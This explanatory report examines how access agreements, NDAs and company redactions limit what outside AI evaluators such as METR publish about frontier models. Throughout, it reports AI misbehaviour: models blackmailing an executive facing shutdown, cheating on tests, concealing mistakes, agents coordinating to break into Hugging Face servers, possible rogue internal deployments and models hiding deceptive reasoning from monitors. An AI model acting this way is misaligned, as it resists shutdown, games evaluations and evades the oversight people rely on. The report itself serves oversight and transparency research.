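Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the secret project that had most excited him had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other work was still secret by default, and MIRI warned that its published work was unrepresentative. The expected trouble with fundraising had not arrived, at least that year, and donors had given so much that MIRI skipped its usual winter campaign. In a later strategy update, MIRI put policy work and public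 communication ahead of research but did not say whether the 2018 rule still applied.

MIRI's failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since most ambitious research fails. But secrecy made it much less likely that outside mathematicians would spot any flaw in the theory in 2018. It also makes the failure less useful to researchers who want to try something similar today, because they can't study the technical work to see where it went wrong.

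MIRI avoided misleading anyone by announcing the policy, giving its reasons and listing the drawbacks, so readers know that a lack of papers doesn't mean MIRI found nothing alarming. A company could be just as open about its review rules without revealing the research they cover.

### What companies publish against themselves

AI companies do publish results that make their products look bad. Google released the paper on leaked training data. OpenAI has published an account of the Hugging Face break-in and work on models that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue their own goals. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which a model working for an invented company learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's best model, tried to blackmail the executive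 in 96% of runs.

These publications are strong evidence that reviewers don't block everything unflattering. A company may publish such results because its researchers insist, because it wants a reputation for honesty, because it needs other laboratories to help with the problem, or because it expects them to leak.

Some unflattering results do a company less harm than others. In Anthropic's experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail as often as Claude, so the result gave customers little reason to switch. A finding that only one company's model behaves badly would hurt that company far more. Former DeepMind researchers said the company was most reluctant to publish such comparisons. A better test of a company's openness is therefore whether it publishes results in which its own model does worse than a competitor's.

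Even a long list of unflattering papers cannot show how much a company withheld. Suppose one laboratory completes 100 safety studies, 60 reassuring and 40 worrying, and publishes 54 of the reassuring ones and 20 of the worrying ones. A second laboratory completes only 74 studies, 54 reassuring and 20 worrying, and publishes them all. Their publication lists look the same, with about 27% of the studies worrying, but 40% of the first laboratory's completed studies were worrying and it withheld half of those.

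This is publication bias, the distortion caused by publishing favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. Medical researchers have been able to measure it because they sometimes have a separate list of the studies conducted. Readers of AI safety papers generally have no such list, so they cannot tell the two laboratories apart. OpenAI's six reports raise the same problem, because readers would need to know how many cases the company investigated and decided not to report.

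Softened papers are even harder to detect because they are still published. Someone counting Google's papers on responsible AI would include the one on recommender systems without knowing that a manager had asked for a positive tone. Outsiders learned about that request only because someone read the correspondence to a reporter.

A company could supply much of the missing information without revealing any research. Each year it could publish how many safety papers its staff submitted for review, and how many of those the reviewers approved unchanged, altered, delayed for more than three months or refused. It could also report which of the three purposes the reviewers gave. If reviewers had changed 30 of 100 drafts for security and two for reputation, the company would have a good answer to its critics, provided someone independent could check a sample of the drafts. The figures would still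 leave out projects that researchers dropped before writing a draft. Google's sensitive topics review would have been especially hard to measure this way, because researchers had to consult lawyers and public relations staff before starting work.

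## Access agreements for outside evaluators before a model's release

A company can restrict what outside evaluators publish, even though they don't work for it, because only the company can supply its model before release and it can insist on reviewing the results in return. METR has described its own agreements in unusual detail. Companies have given METR better terms over the years, but it still depends on their goodwill.

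### What the parties agree on

An access agreement has eight main parts. The table applies them to the hypothetical model that concealed a mistake in 12 of 200 tasks.

| Term | What the parties settle | How it could keep the finding from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the evaluator tests the final model or an earlier one | The company says that later training fixed the problem |
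| Depth of access | Whether the evaluator can read the model's reasoning, remove its safeguards or train it further | The evaluator sees false reports but can't tell lies from errors |
| Time | How long the evaluator has before release | With time for only 20 tasks, it has a 29% chance of seeing no concealment |
| Confidentiality | What the evaluator must keep secret, including whether a test took place | Nobody outside knows that there is a result to ask for |
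| Company review | Who reads the draft and what they may change | "Concealed" becomes "did not report" |
| Publication rights | Whether the evaluator may publish if the company objects | The company vetoes the report |
| Payment | Whether the evaluator receives money or free use of models | An evaluator that needs the next fee goes easy on the company |
| Renewal | Whether the company must provide its next model | The evaluator leaves the finding out to keep its access |

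The model version, depth of access and time that evaluators are given limit what they can find. When METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, it had several early versions but not the one that OpenAI released. It also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task). OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card, which METR later quoted, that nobody could reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities without testing that version and fine-tuning it.

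In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR much more access for GPT-5.6 Sol, providing the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). The reasoning can help evaluators tell a mistaken report from a deliberate lie, since the two can look identical in a model's final answer.

Even a generous agreement can fail for practical reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* described METR's access to an Anthropic model, while taking care not to break an NDA. Anthropic was rebuilding the system that ran the model just when METR needed it to run without interruption, and the people responsible on both sides kept changing. The commenter proposed that once ten people at a laboratory can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. That would give METR more time but would not affect its right to publish.

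METR depends less on AI companies for money than an evaluator funded by fees does. It accepts no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors fund most of its work, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It does accept free use of those companies' models, which it needs for research as well as for testing. If a company ended the relationship, METR would therefore lose access it uses for research, as well as the chance to evaluate that company's models.

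### From private tests to a list of redactions

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under NDA. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect whether the companies released the models. METR later asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model, because it had been trying out methods and had not provided meaningful oversight.

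Under the early agreements, an evaluator could raise objections only with the company. A reader who sees the evaluator's name in a system card may wrongly assume that it would have objected publicly to anything alarming.

By August 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5, METR could publish its own full report, although OpenAI reviewed the text first. METR also tried a new way to learn things that testing can't reveal. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its conclusions depended on and asked the company whether each was true. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

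A checklist is necessary because an evaluator can misread good evidence without knowing how the company trained the model. Suppose METR reads thousands of pages of a model's reasoning and finds no plan to deceive anyone. That is reassuring if the company left the reasoning alone during training, but if it penalised the model for writing about deception, the model may simply have learned not to write about it. The pages would look the same either way, and only the company knows how it trained the model.

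METR staff member Lucas Sato wrote on LessWrong that OpenAI's review led METR to remove details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

Such a list lets readers work out what they are missing. The reasoning extracts probably illustrated points that METR made elsewhere. The missing checklist mattered more, because METR relied on it and readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had confirmed.

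### Judging a company's redactions

Later that year, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked for public comments on the argument and the cuts.

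In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluator judged the redactions by four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether its public reasons for the cuts were right.
3. Balance: whether the cuts were reasonable given both the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
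4. Materiality: whether any cut mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The last criterion, materiality, is probably the most useful to an outsider. A company could redact a concealment rate and truthfully call it commercially sensitive, since customers might leave if they knew it, even if the rate was the most important fact in the report. Asking whether the redaction removed anything material would reveal this, provided that the evaluator is allowed to publish the answer.

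METR found the cuts small and justified on balance, but it asked Anthropic to summarise those about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model and how it differed from Opus 4.1. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the difference in computing power used for training, along with some details about the two versions. METR said these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment, so readers know which parts of the argument they must take on METR's word.

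The review also shows what confidentiality can achieve. METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist and printed the full list of assumptions in its review, although it could not publish the answers. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. An evaluator limited to public information could hardly have asked the question. (METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing staff, but it had managed to interview only one employee when it published.)

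Anthropic's revisions made the published review milder. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. This is a good outcome if the company fixed its report, but readers of the final review can't see how weak the report's first version was.

METR dealt with this the following spring by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the text it first received and one of a revised text. METR (2026) recommended the first review to readers. Medical journals sometimes publish referees' reports for a similar reason.

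METR examined five redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought one of the four contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. For the fifth, METR would have added "operational security" to the stated reason. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. These objections are minor, but a company that expects an evaluator to check its reasons for redacting has less reason to cite security when a passage is merely embarrassing.

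Anthropic reviewed METR's text as well, under a mutual NDA. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about changes in training between two models. Anthropic let METR publish some unflattering information from their private correspondence, including methodological problems in one set of experiments on covert sabotage. These problems made METR worry less about the model's score in those experiments and slightly more about errors in the others.

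Anthropic could also veto the whole review, a power METR said it wanted to replace in future with a right only to redact. A harsher review soon gave some evidence of how Anthropic would use the veto. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic said that none of them believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

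METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The most reassuring answer available to employees was that the chance was below 50%, so someone who thought it was 40% could have chosen that answer. Five of the 16 employees had at first given a more worrying answer, and Anthropic had followed up only with them. METR's summary of its original review (2026) noted that one of the five never directly gave the reassuring answer, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic made no redactions to the review and did not use its veto.

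This is evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the review made the company's methods look careless. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's months of public use. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do with a review concluding that a model it wanted to sell was dangerous.

OpenAI had a similar power over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and METR warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential material. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

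The post reported that METR had caught the model cheating on tests at a higher rate than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. The cheating made a reliable estimate impossible. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. OpenAI allowed METR to publish all of this, which suggests that its reviewers kept to the informal understanding, although they could have departed from it without breaking the contract.

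### The pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied whether AI agents working inside the companies could escape human control, rather than testing one model just before its release. It tested the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information about how staff used and monitored them.

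The result was the first Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one if the company actively investigated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. That summary does not name the companies with the worst systems, which a customer would want to know.

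The publication terms differed from those for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to posts reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR could use. The companies had no right to approve the final report, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy group's article that recommends the pilot to Congress as a model. In the hypothetical case, a company could have stopped METR from publishing the figure of 12 in 200, but not from writing that METR was worried about concealment.

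That is a much better arrangement than a veto, but two other features weaken it. The first is a "silent exit option", which let a company drop out without METR telling the public that it had taken part. This option makes it easier to recruit nervous companies, and METR might not have had four participants without it. But it also means the report may not name every company that started.

The other is METR's dependence on the participants. METR admitted that its need for good relations with them affected which redactions it contested and which unflattering claims it left out. This influence deserves more attention than any count of redactions, because a count excludes claims the evaluator never put in a draft. If an evaluator omits ten claims that it expects a company to resent, and the company then removes one more, the record shows only one redaction.

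METR deserves credit for admitting this, since it could have looked more independent by keeping quiet. A stronger contract would only partly solve the problem, because even an evaluator with an absolute right to publish has to consider that the company may choose someone else next year. A law that guaranteed access for several years, or let a regulator choose the evaluator, would remove more of the pressure.

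Engineers can solve part of the confidentiality problem without a contract. In August 2026, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* described a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an auditing nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. AVERI sent encrypted questions to a protected area of Google's hardware that also held the encrypted model. Both sides had approved the software that ran there, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights. AVERI alone graded the answers.

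AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for Gemini was made public. The test was small, so a score might have meant little. Still, the hardware had already protected the weights and the questions, so protecting them was not a reason to keep a score secret. Whether to publish one still depended on the agreement.

### What a missing report tells a reader

If companies can stop or discourage unfavourable reports, the absence of a report is itself evidence. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious problem, and that an evaluator tests all 100. A report appears for 90% of the sound models but for only 40% of the others:

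| | Report appears | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound models | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Models with a serious problem | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 20 models without a report, 12 have a serious problem. A reader who learns that the evaluator tested a model and published nothing should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 60%.

The reader can do this only if they know a test took place. Suppose the evaluator tested these 100 models out of 500, and the 400 it never tested have problems at the same rate. Then 420 models have no report, and 92 of those (about 22%) have a serious problem. A reader who can't tell the tested models from the untested ones learns almost nothing from a missing report.

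A company therefore gains more protection from keeping a test secret than from keeping its result secret. When the public knows about a test, people may assume the worst if the company vetoes the report, so the company has some reason to allow a mildly unfavourable one. Anthropic gave METR this safeguard in the 2026 reviews by letting it say throughout that a review was under way. An agreement that allows a review to end silently removes that safeguard.

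METR's own rules also make it harder to infer which models it is testing. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists among the easy mistakes confirming that METR does not have access to something. If staff denied having access to nine models and declined to answer about a tenth, anyone could guess that they were testing the tenth.

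The same policy tells staff to base any comment about an AI company only on public information. For example, they should avoid saying that no laboratory can yet do a certain task, because listeners might think METR knows this from a secret test. An evaluator with inside knowledge of unreleased models therefore has to speak about them more carefully than an outsider would.

One remedy is for the evaluator to announce each test when it begins and give a date by which it will publish either a report or a statement that there won't be one. If a company objects that this would reveal its release schedule to competitors, the evaluator could instead announce the test on the day of the model's release. The model's existence would no longer be secret by then, and customers could still take a missing report into account.

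### FrontierMath and a secret sponsor

An agreement can mislead readers about a published result by hiding who paid for it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. It kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in advance. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

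Around the same time, Epoch disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems had not known this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for checking.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred the group from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He added that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

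No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke that promise. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, but that version differed from the one in the announcement and ran with less computing power. Even without any cheating, the secrecy did harm, because mathematicians contributed to the project without knowing a fact that might have changed their minds, and readers of the original paper thought the benchmark was independent.

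The clause is also hard to justify on the usual grounds for confidentiality. OpenAI may have wanted to hide its investment in mathematical reasoning from competitors, and that secrecy has some commercial value for a few months. But OpenAI could have kept the secret while letting Epoch tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying and would see the problems.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models before release. Like METR, it depends on voluntary access, but it does not depend on money from companies or donors. It has said that it will publish only some of its results and withhold material that is proprietary or sensitive for national security. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colours such as red and purple. Prompts could easily bypass the safeguards of all five,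 but customers could not tell which models to avoid.

Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to models before and after release. In the announcement, the institute promised the companies feedback on safety but did not commit to publishing a report. The two institutes published joint results that year for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1, this time naming the models. The reports came out about four weeks after the Claude release and two weeks after o1's.

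American officials also face a stricter duty of confidentiality than private evaluators do. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, a government employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A journalist can't easily get this information through a freedom of information request, because the law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. British law has similar exemptions.

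The American centre has been much blunter about a company it had no such agreement with. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, and reported that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. Politics probably explains some of the difference in tone, since the government had an interest in American companies winning customers, but the centre also had no access to lose and no confidential material to protect.

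Governments have two advantages. They can use classified knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons, to design tests that no private group could run, and they can act on a result without publishing it. In those years, though, the British and American testers had no power to stop a release.

### Testing without an agreement

A researcher who waits until the model is on sale can avoid these contracts and publish anything, including the company's name and an unfavourable comparison with a competitor. METR sometimes waits, but the three reports it lists as having no company involvement all concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen.

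The drawback is that the results arrive after customers have started using the model, and the researcher usually can't read the raw reasoning that would help distinguish the model's lies from its errors.

They have also accepted the company's terms of service, which typically forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who sends a model hundreds of dangerous requests to see which it refuses looks much like a criminal doing the same thing, so the company may suspend the account halfway through the study. In principle, it could also sue or argue that the researcher broke a law against computer misuse.

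In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

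"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers, as many companies already do for people who responsibly report security flaws. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Because that policy concerns security flaws, it is unclear whether it covers someone testing a model for lying to its users or discriminating against them. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' main difficulty was the companies' control over accounts, which copyright law could not fix.

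Companies have a serious objection to the technical safe harbour. They can't tell whether a user who claims to be a researcher is a criminal, and if they had to leave every such account open, they would lose one of their main defences against misuse. Longpre and his colleagues suggested that universities or another independent body could vet researchers in advance, and that suspended users could appeal to someone outside the company. Vetting would exclude some capable amateurs, who have found many of the best-known ways around safeguards, so appeals would still matter for people without university backing.

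The company should not decide alone who counts as acting in good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from a researcher who found something embarrassing. The disclosure rules also need a deadline. Computer security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The same period would suit a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but researchers need not wait that long to publish a figure such as the concealment rate.

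## Evaluators working inside the companies and what is redacted from their reports

An evaluator outside a company sees only the models and documents the company sends. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's, and can ask about things the company didn't think to send. Anthropic took in a team of embedded evaluators from METR in October 2026, and a month later OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. Both companies kept the right to remove information from what the evaluators publish. Anthropic used that right to remove most of the best evidence from METR's November report on the company.

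### Six days at OpenAI

METR had tried a short version of the arrangement that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, to investigate at its offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI asked them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

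OpenAI gave the investigators the messages, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and time with nine of its researchers. They could request more data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search misses any agent that helped in a way the searcher didn't anticipate. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity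 on the board. Other evaluators who depend on a company for data could use the same check, but it works only if the list of messages is nearly complete.

The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. It also excluded events after 13 July, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

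A company can keep more out of a report by narrowing the questions investigators examine than by deleting sentences from what they write, and it then has no redactions to explain. Readers know about the exclusions here because OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let them publish only 30. They paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from quotations. A competitor might train a model on large amounts of another model's reasoning, but 100 short passages would be of little use for that, so it isn't obvious why OpenAI stopped at 30. Perhaps some of the passages revealed how OpenAI trains its models.

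OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it.

As in METR's spring pilot with four companies, the desire for future access influenced the text. The investigators wrote that they had been aware that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and in discussing redactions. They stood by their conclusions. (OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the investigation, about five weeks after the report came out.)

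The investigators also depended on OpenAI's model to analyze the transcripts. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A model from another developer would have had less reason to be lenient, but using one would have required OpenAI to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

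### What the companies agreed to in the autumn

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to give embedded evaluators lasting access to the company. He wanted them to check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

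Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team of evaluators on 15 October. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and share evidence and conclusions drawn from it with the public.

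EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks. They can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Unlike in METR's earlier reviews, Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

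OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. OpenAI agreed on a scope with each. All four may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR had set out its own approach on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cites two rights from that approach. METR may say whether the company redacted anything, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. These rights prevent a company from hiding an important cut from readers, though they don't help METR publish the removed material.

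| Term | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Less than METR's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow grounds | More limited rights to publish | Confidential information |
| Right to reveal that something was redacted | Yes, under METR's October approach | Unclear | Part of METR's approach; unclear for the others |
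| Delay | None reported | Unclear | OpenAI may request it |
| Funding | No payment; free use of models | Anthropic pays Accenture; unclear for SecureBio | METR takes no payment; unclear for the others |
| Termination | No guaranteed term reported | No guaranteed term reported | No guaranteed term reported |

The two companies differ most clearly in their grounds for redaction. Nearly everything an assessor learns inside OpenAI is confidential, so OpenAI could remove the finding that the hypothetical model concealed 12 deletions in 200 tasks without giving any further reason. Anthropic could remove it only on one of its narrower grounds, which might be possible if commercial sensitivity is one of them.

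OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is weaker on paper than a right to impose one, but an assessor who hopes for another assignment will probably agree to most requests. A fixed limit, such as 30 days, would help both sides because the assessor wouldn't have to decide each time how much a refusal would damage the relationship.

The missing guarantee on termination matters most, because a company that can't veto a report can still end the evaluator's access the next day. The company could give up most of that influence by promising two years of access that only a serious security breach could end sooner.

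### METR's report on research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

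Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR said so in the first paragraph of its report.

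The report has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR noted that even describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic had asked it to withhold. It stated, however, that every redaction important to its conclusions was covered by a description in the table or elsewhere in the text. A reader can therefore find out roughly where the gaps are, and how each main conclusion depends on them:

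| METR's conclusion | Evidence in public | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | Growth in a benchmark index, with alternative calculations | Other evidence behind the overall judgement |
| Faster growth in computing power is not the cause | METR's statement that it is confident of this | Much of the internal data, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive |
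| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Some interview remarks and staff polls | Part of the evidence for preferring this explanation to others |

The benchmark result is the easiest to check. METR found that Anthropic's version of an index combining scores from many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Outsiders can run similar tests on Anthropic's released models and see whether the trend changed around then.

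An outsider can also dispute the figure without seeing confidential information. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

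When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A figure of 1.4 would mean that Anthropic made about 17 months' worth of progress in the past year, measured at the old pace, while 1.9 would mean about 23 months' worth.

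The cause of the acceleration is much harder to check. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still spend the week waiting for a training run.

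A reader who disagrees with the 80% figure would struggle to dispute it, because some of the evidence METR used to choose between the explanations is redacted. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, so the redactions do more harm than they would if they hid only a few clear measurements.

### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

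Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who confirmed the company's non-disparagement terms in 2024 and is now responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on X. Brinsa, quoting an Associated Press report, writes that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. But McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

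The reason is a good one here because evidence about why research has sped up often shows how to speed it up. If, for example, METR had learned that dividing work among agents in a particular way halved the time an experiment took, publishing that would help a competitor do the same. People who worry that AI is advancing too quickly should also want Anthropic to keep such a method to itself.

Protecting trade secrets would be a bad reason to withhold most findings about misbehaviour, such as a concealment rate. So the November report shows that evaluators are likely to lose most of their evidence on a subject where it overlaps with a trade secret, but not that this will happen whatever they study.

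Even here, Anthropic's reason may not cover every redaction. Anthropic let METR publish the headline finding that the company is improving twice as fast as before, which could make competitors hurry more than many of the redacted details would. Outsiders can't tell how many of those details would have been useful to a competitor. In earlier reviews, METR judged whether a company's redactions were justified and whether they were important. A similar judgement of these redactions would tell readers more than Anthropic's description does.

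The redactions could also expire. A figure for computing power in October 2026 will be much less useful to a competitor in 2028, but researchers will still want it then to check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. Whenever Anthropic redacts something, it could set a date for reviewing the redaction.

A second evaluator could check METR's reading sooner if Anthropic showed the full report to a group that had no part in writing it. That group could publish a page saying whether it agreed. But each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak, and METR reported two security incidents in August. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

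### A comparison only an insider could make

The most useful result of METR's access may be in a shorter document it published on the same day. Anthropic had released a Risk Report in August and given METR a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

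METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version said "less than two", which was true, but readers who had only that version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

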